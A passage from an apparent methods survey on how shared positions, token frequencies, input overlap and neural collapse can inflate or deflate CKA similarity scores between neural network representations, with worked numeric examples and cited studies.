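A token usually enters a network as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so nothing in the inputs favors placing the embedding of 5 closer to that of 6 than to that of 90. For 113 one-hot tokens, γ is 112, so by the formula for random layers, two random tables of 128-dimensional embeddings should score 0.53, which equals the chance floor.

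Deconfounded CKA is unsuitable for embeddings of one-hot tokens. The regression subtracts the same amount from every eigenvalue, leaving eigenvalues that always sum to zero. The rescaling factor depends on this sum, so it is also zero and the score is undefined. Leaving the factor out would raise the score in the eight-token example from 0.90 to 0.97, even though there was no input similarity to remove.

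Whole sequences can resemble each other even when single tokens do not. In addition modulo 113, for example, the inputs "5 + 7" and "5 + 9" both contain 5. Suppose the last hidden state of an untrained network is the average of the two numbers' embeddings. Inputs that share a number are then close together in every such network. Two such networks, each with 128 dimensions, would score about 0.53 over all 12,769 possible inputs, while shuffling the rows would give less than 0.01. The 0.53 comes entirely from overlap between the inputs, and debiased CKA would not remove it.

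To correct for such overlap, a researcher needs a measure of similarity between sequences. One option is to count the positions where two sequences have the same token. The permutations [3, 1, 4, 2] and [3, 1, 2, 4] match in two positions. Counting shared tokens regardless of order would not distinguish permutations of the same length, because they all contain the same numbers.

Meng and colleagues found that their descents and recoils networks were more similar when one received a permutation and the other its inverse than when both received the same permutation. Slot agreement between inputs cannot explain this increase, because inverting two permutations does not change the number of slots in which they agree. For example, two permutations both have 4 in slot 2 exactly when their inverses both have 2 in slot 4.

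### How position enters a hidden state

Hidden states from different positions differ for reasons that have little to do with the tokens. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate these influences by splitting the hidden state at position t of sequence c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The global mean μ is the average hidden state over all sequences and positions. The position mean pos(t) is the average hidden state at position t across all sequences, minus μ. The context mean ctx(c) is the average hidden state over all positions in sequence c, minus μ. The residual is what remains, including the effect of a particular token at a particular position.

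For example, suppose one neuron has the values 5 and 2 at the two positions of one sequence, and 7 and 2 in another. Relative to the global mean of 4, the position means are +2 and −2, and the context means are −0.5 and +0.5. Position accounts for 16/18, or 89%, of the neuron's variance.

Many transformers add a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so every hidden state directly encodes its position. Causal transformers can also encode position without these vectors, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. An untrained network attends to all of these about equally, so a start token that opens every sequence has a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third. After one such attention layer, the mean hidden states at each position lie on a straight line with this spacing in every network, so CKA between these means in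 two untrained networks would be 1.

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) found a common position pattern across tasks. They trained six-layer transformers with 10.6 million parameters and no position vectors to add numbers, reverse digit strings, find a digit's index or recover how a string had been reordered. They then checked whether each hidden state was more similar to those at nearer positions in the same sequence than to those at farther ones. Their score is the share of comparisons where it was, so chance is 0.5.

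| Layer | Untrained, range over four tasks | Trained, range over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.47–0.49 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Layer 1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Layer 2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Layer 6 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.76–0.85 |

The pattern appeared after a single attention layer and was the same for all four tasks. Training weakened it but did not remove it. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to overlapping contexts, since the hidden states at positions 10 and 11 combine almost the same earlier tokens. The pattern disappeared only when they used unusually large initial weights.

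Larger models show similar effects. Many use rotary position encodings, which are designed so that position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) nevertheless found traces of absolute position in the attention of three such models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*). The traces arise because later positions divide their attention among more tokens, and because they read from the first position, whose hidden state depends only on its own token since it can attend only to itself. In the smallest model, the traces were about as strong for random tokens as for natural text.

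The effect was concentrated at the start of the sequence. It was about a quarter as strong at positions 5 to 11 as at positions 0 to 4, and it halved again over the next 13 positions. Inputs to small networks are often only a few tokens long, so all of their positions may fall where the effect is strongest.

### How much of a hidden state is position?

Song and Zhong measured the size of the position component in several transformers by its relative norm. This is the strength of the strongest direction among the position means, divided by the strength of the strongest direction among all hidden states after subtracting the global mean. A relative norm of 0.84 therefore does not mean that position accounts for 84% of the variance.

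| Network | Text | Relative norm, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network trained on Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 0.84 |
| BERT | Web pages | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | Web pages | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | Wikipedia | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 | Web pages | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 | Code | 0.21 |

The first three networks add position vectors to the embeddings, while BLOOM and Llama 2 encode position within attention. This probably explains much of the difference. Small networks that add position vectors may therefore resemble GPT-2 more than Llama 2 in this respect.

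The averages hide large differences between layers. In GPT-2, the relative norm on web pages stayed above 0.97 up to layer 8 and then fell to 0.08 in the final layer. Shared positions could therefore make two networks appear similar in their middle layers but not in their final layer.

The position means also formed a smooth curve in most of the language models, with nearby positions close together. The curve persisted when Song and Zhong gave BLOOM random tokens, so it did not depend on meaningful text.

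In a four-layer transformer that the authors trained on addition, the position means jumped abruptly between some neighbouring positions. Slowly varying patterns accounted for only about 50% of the means' similarity structure, compared with 99% in GPT-2, and a version with rotary encodings was similarly irregular. The authors attribute the irregularity to training on arithmetic instead of language. If they are right, two networks trained on tasks with the same input format might also share an irregular position pattern, which would be easy to mistake for a common solution.

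### When position dominates CKA

The effect of position on CKA depends on what each row of the tables represents. Some studies, including *Unraveling Syntax*, use one row for every position in every sequence. The position means then add the same kind of variation to both tables. Because CKA squares the variances, even a modest position component can dominate the score if it lies in few directions.

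Suppose position accounts for 30% of the variance in each of two networks, spread equally over two directions, and has the same geometry in both. The other 70% is spread over 50 directions that are unrelated between the networks. Their CKA is

(0.3² / 2) / (0.3² / 2 + 0.7² / 50) ≈ 0.82

Two is a realistic number of directions for GPT-2, because Song and Zhong measured an effective dimensionality of about 2 for its position means in most layers.

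The first position can have an even larger effect. Song and Zhong excluded it because it distorted their results. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the first position produced extremely large values in the middle layers of nearly all the language models examined, regardless of which token was there.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and found that massive activations can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers into a single direction. Excluding the first position reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%. If two networks each had 97% of their variance in a direction that only separated the first position from the rest, their CKA would be at least 0.999.

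Small networks may not develop such extreme values. A researcher can check by computing the leading component's share of the variance with and without the first position.

Extreme values can also lower the score if they vary differently in the two networks. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared two language models with different architectures, after excluding the first position in the one that needed it. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained versions but only about 0.01 for the trained ones. A nearest-neighbour measure was instead higher for the trained versions (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06). Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few dimensions with very large values. The high CKA for the untrained versions may be partly due to chance, because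 the comparison used only a few dozen words.

Another option is to average the hidden states over each sequence, which leaves one row per sequence. If all sequences have the same length, the position means contribute the same vector to every row, and centering removes it. If the lengths differ, each row also reflects its sequence's length. A very large first hidden state makes this worse, because it contributes more to a short sequence's average than to a long one's. Before excluding the first position, Cárdenas Piepereit found that the averaged states of almost any two words had a cosine similarity near 1.

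Averaging over positions also discards information that may matter. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses CKA to decide which layers of a language model to merge. In Mistral-7B, 5% of the positions accounted for 68% of the variance across positions, and choosing layers by CKA over all positions gave a better compressed model than averaging the positions first. In two other models, where the same share of positions accounted for about 15%, averaging worked better.

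### Removing position from the comparison

The simplest remedy is to compare hidden states at only one position. Every row then has the same position mean, which centering removes. Meng and colleagues did this, so position cannot account for the similarity they found. The position should have the same role in both tasks, such as the last token before the answer.

A researcher who wants to use every position can instead subtract the position means. For each network, the researcher averages the hidden states at each position over many sequences, then subtracts that average from every hidden state at that position. In the example with a score of 0.82, only the unrelated 70% of the variance would remain, and the score would fall to its chance level.

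The averages need enough sequences to be accurate, and even with 100 independent sequences, each still contains about 1% of the variance due to content. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) estimates position means in the same way for models with rotary encodings, which have no position vectors to read directly. It tests the estimate with 4 to 128 sequences of random tokens. Random tokens help because no token is more common at one position than at another, while in ordinary data the average at a position may also reflect which tokens usually occur there.

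Subtracting the means does not remove every effect of position. Neighbouring hidden states in the same sequence still resemble each other because they combine nearly the same tokens, which is the pattern Zuo and colleagues found. Hidden states may also vary less at later positions, since an average over many tokens changes less between sequences than an average over two. Both effects could appear in any two causal networks, including untrained ones.

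Computing CKA separately at each position avoids these problems while still using all the data. Each comparison then contains only one row per sequence. The scores also show where in the sequence the networks are similar, which a single score over all positions would not show.

The row-shuffle test can measure how much position contributes to a score. Shuffling whole sequences while keeping the positions within each one in order breaks the match between contents but preserves the match between positions. In the earlier example, the score would stay at about 0.82 after this shuffle but fall almost to zero if all rows were shuffled freely. The difference between the two shuffled scores is the part due to position.

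Any of these corrections can remove real structure along with the confound. For example, a network that counts fixed points has to use each entry's position, so correcting for shared positions can remove information the task requires.

### Why token embeddings are mostly unaffected

Position is mainly a problem for hidden states, because a token's embedding does not change with its position. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, token embeddings scored near 0.5, which is consistent with this.

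Position can still influence an embedding indirectly if a token always occurs in the same slot, such as an equals sign that always comes fourth, because all of the token's training happens at that position. The effect could be larger if a task used one set of tokens for the first slot and another for the second. Two networks might then separate the two sets in their embeddings, even if neither task required the distinction.

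The inputs in many synthetic tasks are more balanced. In a dataset of all possible sums modulo 113, every number occurs equally often in both slots. In a uniformly random permutation, every number is equally likely to occur in any slot. Position is therefore no systematic reason for some numbers' embeddings to be closer together than others.

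## Can token frequency produce a high score?

Token frequency can produce a high score because training separates common answers from rare ones along a single direction. CKA ignores which direction each network uses, so two networks can match in this respect even if they have learned nothing else in common. The effect begins in the output layer and reaches the token embeddings mainly when a network uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them.

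### How a network acquires a frequency axis

A network that predicts tokens has an output vector eᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. It computes the inner product of each output vector with the last hidden state h, then converts the results into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p for the correct token. Under plain gradient descent, a training example with correct token t changes each output vector by

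Δeᵢ = η(δᵢₜ − pᵢ)h

Here η is the learning rate, and δᵢₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state, and all the others move away from it (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025, *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*).

A network with small initial weights gives every token a probability of about 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Its hidden states also say little about the answer yet. Averaged over the training data, the change is then approximately

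Δeᵢ ≈ η(qᵢ − 1/V)h̄

where qᵢ is the share of examples with token i as the answer and h̄ is the mean hidden state. All the output vectors move along the same line. Common answers move one way, rare answers move the other way, and a token of exactly average frequency stays where it is.

The line points in a different direction in each network, but the inner products depend only on how far each token has moved along it. If two output tables contained only this movement, their CKA would be r², the squared correlation between the two lists of answer frequencies. Because the correlation is squared, two tasks with opposite frequencies would get the same CKA as two tasks with identical frequencies.

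The axis can produce a high score even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose it accounts for 20% of the variance in each of two tables of 128-dimensional output vectors for 113 tokens, and the remaining variance is evenly spread and unrelated between the tables. Ordinary CKA would be about 0.91, compared with 0.53 without the axis, and debiased CKA would still be about 0.89. Shuffling the rows would lower ordinary CKA to about 0.16, so the similarity would be highly significant under the row-shuffle test.

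The axis changes form as training continues. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai et al., 2024) shows that a token's position along the mean hidden state should become roughly linear in the logarithm of its average predicted probability. In four language models with 137 million to 6 billion parameters, a linear regression on the output vectors explained 86% to 89% of the variation in these log probabilities. Most of the relationship was in the top principal components, which have the most influence on CKA. Editing a token's vector along this direction also changed its probability by roughly the intended factor, up to 20, so the axis affects predictions. It appeared very early in training, before the parameters were clearly converging.

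It is less clear whether the axis survives in a small network that has solved its task. The derivation by Cho and colleagues assumes that the inner products are small and similar to each other, which isn't true of a network that gives the correct answer with near certainty. An output layer with a separate bias for each token can also store some of the frequencies in those biases instead of in the vectors.

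### Synthetic tasks are less uniform than they look

In a training set of all 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, each number appears equally often as an input, but the answers may be far from balanced. If the task is to find the maximum, the answer is k for 2k + 1 of the pairs, so it is 112 for 225 pairs and 0 for only one. If the task is multiplication modulo 113, the answer is 0 whenever either number is 0, which happens for 225 pairs.

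| Task | Number of pairs with each answer |
|---|---|
| Sum or difference modulo 113 | 113 for every answer |
| Product modulo 113 | 225 for 0, 112 for every other answer |
| Maximum | 2k + 1 for answer k, rising from 1 to 225 |
| Minimum | 225 − 2k for answer k, falling from 225 to 1 |
| Absolute difference | 113 for 0, then 226 − 2k, falling from 224 to 2 |

The squared correlations between these lists show which pairs of tasks would share an early frequency axis:

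| Pair of tasks | CKA of the frequency axes alone |
|---|---|
| Maximum and minimum | 1.00 |
| Maximum and absolute difference | 0.97 |
| Maximum and product | 0.03 |
| Absolute difference and product | 0.00 |

Sums and differences modulo 113 have no frequency axis among the numbers because every answer is equally common. If the axes later follow log frequency, the value for maximum and minimum falls to about 0.44. This is because the logarithm stretches the differences between rare answers and compresses those between common ones.

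In the maximum and minimum tasks, the frequency axis is hard to distinguish from an axis for number size, because an answer's frequency is a linear function of its size. Both tasks require a network to compare numbers by size, but neither requires it to store how common an answer is. Retraining on examples weighted so that every answer is equally common would help to separate frequency from size.

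Even in balanced tasks, training separates tokens that are never the answer from those that can be, along an axis. If the vocabulary includes an equals sign, for example, early training moves its output vector away from those of all the numbers. Any two tasks with the same format would share this separation. Leaving such tokens out of the comparison removes its effect on the score.

Tasks related by a mathematical identity can have identical answer frequencies too. Inverting a permutation turns its descents into recoils, so among all permutations of a given length, as many have three descents as have three recoils. Answer frequencies could therefore contribute to the higher scores Meng and colleagues found for related properties. But these frequencies cannot explain why the same two networks became more similar when one received the inverse permutations, because changing the inputs at test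 time does not change the frequencies in training.

### When the axis reaches the token embeddings

Many networks use the same table for token embeddings and output vectors, a practice called weight tying. Gradients from the output side therefore update the token embeddings directly. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a tied language model with about a billion parameters, the output side contributed about 70% of the total gradient norm during the first 1,000 training steps.

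The finished table also resembled an output table more than an input table. Lopardo and colleagues used a linear map to align it with each of the two tables of an untied model. The average cosine similarity between matching tokens was 0.72 for the output table and 0.53 for the input table. When they retrained the tied model with input gradients five times as large, its table became slightly more similar to an untied input table (0.216 to 0.222) and slightly less similar to an untied output table (0.384 to 0.369). Each setting had only one training run.

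Small networks that tie their input and output embeddings are likely to share a frequency axis in their token embeddings when trained on maximum and minimum. In untied networks, the axis would begin in the output vectors, so comparing only token embeddings would mostly avoid it at first.

Untied token embeddings can still come to reflect frequency. Cho and colleagues predicted log probabilities from the token embeddings of two untied language models. The embeddings explained 81% of the variation in one model and 66% in the other, compared with 86% and 88% for the output vectors. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the similarities between words' embeddings increasingly matched their similarities in frequency rank as training went on. The embeddings of common words settled early, while those of rare words kept traces of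 their random starting vectors.

Many studies look at the length, or norm, of each vector instead of its position along an axis. They agree that norms often depend on frequency, but not on how:

- After 10,000 steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that norms in tied tables and untied output tables rose with frequency and then fell for the most common tokens. Norms in the untied input table had barely changed since initialization.
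- *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger language model. The median norm of its token embeddings rose from 0.78 for rare tokens to 1.11 for common ones and then dipped to 1.05, while the norms of its output vectors were uncorrelated with frequency.
- Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured correlations between norm and frequency of −0.47 to −0.66 in models trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. A modified version of Adam reversed the sign, giving correlations of 0.77 to 0.87.

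The differences may come from the optimiser, the stage of training or the architecture. They matter less when comparing two networks trained in the same way, because both would probably develop the same kind of trend.

Token frequency can affect how much embeddings move during training as well as where they end up. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked embeddings across checkpoints after the initial phase of training. In two families of language models, the embeddings of common tokens stayed closer to their own average positions than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. The trend was weak or absent in a third family, whose developers balanced the training data across languages. Two networks may therefore agree more closely on common tokens simply because those embeddings have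 settled.

Centering partly protects hidden states from the output-side effect. Early in training, the average gradient pushes the hidden states for all inputs in roughly the same direction, and centering removes this shared shift. But hidden states can still reflect the frequency of the tokens a network reads. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied a few dimensions with unusually large weights in the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The size of a token's hidden state in these dimensions correlated with the token's training frequency much more strongly than in random dimensions. They found no such dimensions in two transformers for proteins and audio, and suggest this may be because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. If so, many small networks would not develop them either.

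### Frequency among the inputs

A token's embedding changes only when the token occurs in the input, unless the embedding and output weights are tied. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, derived equations for these changes in small networks with small initial weights. The size of each token's update is proportional to how often the token occurs. Early in training, the update's direction depends mainly on how often each answer occurs when that token is in the input. Relationships that involve other input tokens have little effect at first because their terms in the equations contain additional factors of the small initial weights.

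Their experiments matched this account. They gave one token random labels from a chosen distribution (uniform, normal, Poisson or exponential), and its early embedding closely reproduced that distribution when passed through the output layer. In ordinary addition, nearby numbers have similar label distributions. For example, if inputs range from 1 to N, 5 can produce sums from 6 to N + 5, and 6 can produce sums from 7 to N + 6. The embeddings first formed an ordered line and later separated odd from even numbers.

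In modular addition, every number leads to every answer equally often, so all numbers have the same label distribution. The embeddings first aligned in almost the same direction while the network made no progress on the task, then formed a ring as it began to learn. Centering removes most of what the aligned embeddings have in common. But if some numbers occurred more often in the input, their embeddings would move further in the shared direction, and centering would not remove this difference. Two networks with the same uneven inputs could then have similar representations before either had learned anything about its task.

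Training on a random subset of the data can make the inputs slightly uneven even in balanced tasks. With 30% of the 12,769 pairs, each number occurs about 68 times across the two slots, give or take 7. Two tasks that use the same subset have the same deviations. The effect is probably small, and using a separate random subset for each network removes it.

When the inputs are balanced, label distributions follow from the task's rule, so similarity between them counts as shared structure under the definitions used here, though a coarse kind. Maximum and ordinary addition both give neighbouring numbers similar label distributions, so networks trained on them could both arrange the numbers in order long before they learned to compute different functions. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, covered in the next section, show that a feature's prevalence in training can also affect how much of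 the variance in a representation it accounts for.

### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

Fu, Zhou and colleagues show in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) that a frequency table can produce a pattern that looks like learned arithmetic. They studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which was a single token. Most of their experiments used networks with 230 to 320 million parameters, trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. These networks are far larger than the small ones considered here.

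Researchers listed the number embeddings in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which separates a sequence into waves with different periods. A spike at period 10 means that part of the embedding tends to repeat every ten numbers. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every type of model they examined, including transformers, LSTMs and classical word vectors. The same spikes appeared in a table of how often each number occurred in the text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours.

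Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. If a network had organised the numbers by their last digit, a probe should be able to predict the remainder after division by 10. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction.

| Source of the number vectors | κ for remainder after dividing by 2 | κ for remainder after dividing by 10 |
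|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Ordinary LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| Frequency table | about 0 | about 0 |

The ordinary LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe did no better than guessing. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the frequency table, which suggests its number embeddings contained little besides token frequency.

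A strong frequency pattern could give two networks a high CKA score even if a probe can read remainders from only one of them, though Fu and colleagues did not measure CKA.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the difference. When the N numbers are grouped by their remainder after division by T, the variance between the group averages equals Φ/N, where Φ is the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics (periods T/2, T/3 and so on). If Φ is zero, all the groups have the same average, and a probe that relies on differences between averages cannot work.

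The theorem as stated is stronger than this because it limits every linear probe, but it has exceptions. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 all have embedding 0. Both groups average 0, so the embeddings have no power at period 2. A threshold at −0.5 still classifies five of the six numbers correctly, because the groups have different spreads. Separating the groups by their averages therefore requires a spike, but a linear probe can beat chance without one.

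The other half of the theorem is that a spike does not guarantee a successful probe, however large it is. Fu and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional embedding:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

The second factor, ⌊n/T⌋, is the number of complete blocks of T numbers below n. The size of A determines the differences between the group averages, and therefore Φ. Changing B changes the spread within each group but not those differences. With T = 10, A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers ending in the same digit are close together, and a linear probe is almost perfect. With B = 31, Φ is the same, but numbers with different last digits are interleaved all along the line, and the best linear probe is correct only about 11% of the time.

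In more than one dimension, the result also depends on whether the differences between groups lie in directions where each group varies a lot. The spectrum does not show this because it sums power over all dimensions. In the LSTM, the variance within groups was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. With this ratio, Fu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on how well the groups separate differ by a factor of about 77,000 for T = 10. Adding residual connections, which let each layer's input bypass the layer, reduced the ratio to 1,048 and made the remainders partly readable.

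### Retraining on altered text

Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered data to find out which properties of the text produced the spikes and which made the remainders readable. In the Unigram Replace condition, they replaced every number with one drawn at random from the original frequency distribution, which removed any relationship between the numbers and the surrounding text. In the Swap Numbers condition, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the data, which preserved the usual sequences of numbers but separated them from the words around them. Other conditions limited how much context the network could use, or how many numbers could interact within it.

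| Training condition | κ for remainder after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers interact | 53.0 |
| No numbers interact | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | about 0 |

The spikes persisted in every condition, so frequency alone is enough to produce them. Readable remainders, however, depend on the contexts in which numbers occur. This difference also affected later training on addition, in which Fu and colleagues found that the original network learned substantially faster than the Unigram Replace network.

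A researcher who compared only the spectra of these networks would conclude that they had all learned the same thing. Unigram Replace is a useful test because any similarity that remains under it does not depend on the relationships between numbers and their contexts.

### Addition with one token or several

Training on a task can also produce the same periods. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from scratch on addition alone. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the network read and wrote them in blocks of up to three digits. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

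When each number was split into several tokens, networks trained with two different optimisers both developed sharp spikes in their spectra, and probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With one token per number, the spectra varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to modular addition, which the network has to solve only in the multi-token task. There, each output block is the sum of two input blocks and a possible carry, modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. The single-token task never wraps around, so nothing in it favours these periods.

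The periods also changed with the number system. In networks trained on six-digit addition in base 15, probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. The probes failed in base 16. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16, unlike 10 and 15, not being the product of two smaller numbers that share no common factor.

Answer frequencies are uneven in the single-token task too. A sum s comes from s + 1 different pairs, so 999 is the answer 1,000 times as often as 0. But these frequencies change smoothly with the size of the sum, so they could produce an axis from small to large numbers but not spikes at particular periods. Token frequency can explain a pattern only if the frequencies are uneven in a way that would produce it, which a researcher can calculate in a synthetic task.

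### Why co-occurrence is harder to control

Two tokens co-occur when they appear near each other in the training data. Controlling for co-occurrence is much harder than controlling for frequency. A vocabulary of 113 tokens has 113 frequencies but 6,328 pairs of different tokens, and removing some pairs may not remove the pattern they helped to create.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study this in word-embedding models, which learn only from co-occurrence. These models approximately represent the strongest patterns in a table with the entries

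M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual frequencies. The entry is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance. Because the formula divides by the individual frequencies, making all words equally common would not remove the pattern.

In English text, how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry makes the months' embeddings vary as sines and cosines of the time of year, so the two strongest components arrange the months in a circle. Historical years form an open curve for a similar reason. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models, which suggests that the shapes do not depend much on the architecture or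 training task.

They then removed all the month–month entries from a table for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, although the plot left out May, which has other meanings. Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Adding a few strongly seasonal words recovered the order, but adding number words did not.

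Their explanation is that the time of year influences many words at once. The seasonal pattern gets stronger with more seasonal words, but the table has only 144 month–month entries. With enough seasonal words, removing those entries changes too little to affect the strongest components. Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since remainders stayed partly readable even when no two numbers could interact.

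A synthetic dataset has no hidden variable, such as season, linking its tokens unless the researcher adds one. When the two inputs are independent, they co-occur as often as chance predicts. However, their co-occurrence with the answer comes from the task. In the maximum task, an input of 80 never occurs with an answer below 80, and reweighting the examples can't change that unless it removes every example with an input of 80.

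Sums modulo 113 are an exception. In the full set of input pairs, each number in a given input slot occurs exactly once with each answer, so neither token frequency nor pairwise co-occurrence can distinguish one number from another. The rule is present only in the combination of both inputs and the answer. The same is true of differences modulo 113. If networks trained on the full set of pairs for these two tasks have similar number embeddings, neither frequency nor pairwise co-occurrence can explain the similarity.

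## Can the loss and the optimiser produce a high score?

The loss can produce a high score. In one extreme case, where training pushes all classes equally far apart and the researcher compares one vector per class, any two networks have a CKA of 1. The optimiser affects the score less directly. Many hidden geometries solve the same task equally well, and the training procedure influences which one a network develops. Training usually gives more variance to features that are simple, common or learned early. Two networks can therefore score highly because they share an easy feature, even if the rest of their tasks have little in common.

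### Neural collapse

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling after a network classifies every training example correctly, because the network can still become more confident. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes a pattern called neural collapse, which appears in the last layer of classifiers during this phase. The hidden states of all inputs in a class move towards a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and equally far apart. Each class's output vector also comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.

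Points that are all equally far apart form a simplex. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and K classes need K − 1 dimensions. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with $d=K$* (2024) gives the Gram matrix of a simplex of K unit vectors:

G = K/(K − 1) × (I − J/K)

I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones, so the diagonal entries of G are 1 and all the others are −1/(K − 1). The expression in brackets is the centering matrix, which subtracts each column's mean from that column. Centering twice has the same effect as centering once, so centering G does not change it.

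Suppose every token is its own class, as with the 113 possible answers in addition modulo 113. If two networks have fully collapsed, their tables of output vectors have the same centered Gram matrix up to a constant factor, so their CKA is exactly 1. This holds for any two tasks with the same number of classes. In networks with tied weights, the token embeddings are also the output vectors, so their CKA would also be 1.

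Random vectors approach the same arrangement as their dimension grows, because they become nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. This also explains why the floor for unrelated tables approaches 1. By the formula d/(n + d), 113 random vectors would need about 11,000 dimensions to score 0.99, whereas neural collapse can produce a perfect score in 112 dimensions.

The row-shuffle test detects this problem. All pairs of tokens are equally far apart, so shuffling the tokens leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, and every shuffled score and the p-value are 1. Debiased CKA is undefined for a perfect simplex because its numerator and denominator are both zero. In a real network that comes close to a simplex, debiased CKA would depend only on the small departures from equal spacing, which may be mostly noise.

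### Collapsed hidden states can also score 0

CKA can instead fall to 0 when each row of the table is an input rather than a class. Suppose two networks each give a yes-or-no answer, both answers are equally common, and the two tasks' answers are independent. In the eight-token example, one network could report property 2 and the other property 3. After full collapse, each network's hidden states occupy two points, one for yes and one for no. The columns of one table are then uncorrelated with those of the other, so CKA is 0.

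If the answers are related, the score depends on how often they agree. When the two tasks have the same answer for a share p of the inputs, the correlation between the answers is 2p − 1 and

CKA = (2p − 1)²

Two tasks that agree on 75% of inputs would score 0.25, and two that agree on 90% would score 0.64. Two tasks that always disagree would score 1, because they divide the inputs into the same two groups.

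Sums and differences modulo 113 show how much the choice of rows matters. Each combination of a sum and a difference occurs for exactly one of the 12,769 input pairs, so knowing the sum doesn't help predict the difference. If networks trained on these two tasks collapsed fully, their last hidden states would score 0 over all inputs, while their output vectors would score 1. Neither score would be evidence of how the networks compute their answers.

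The same applies to a seed baseline from the last layer. Two fully collapsed networks trained on the same task score 1 because they give the same answers, even if their earlier layers work differently. Comparing earlier layers is therefore more informative.

### Categories that both networks recognise

Classes can dominate the score even without full collapse. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper on vision models, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When the images span many categories, agreement about categories dominates.

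For example, suppose ten equally common categories account for half of the variance in each of two networks, and their centres form a simplex. The other half is spread over 100 directions that are unrelated between the networks. Ten centres occupy nine directions, so the score is

CKA = (0.5² / 9) / (0.5² / 9 + 0.5² / 100) ≈ 0.92

If the researcher used images from only one category, centring the table would remove that category's mean, and the score would fall to the chance level for the remaining variation.

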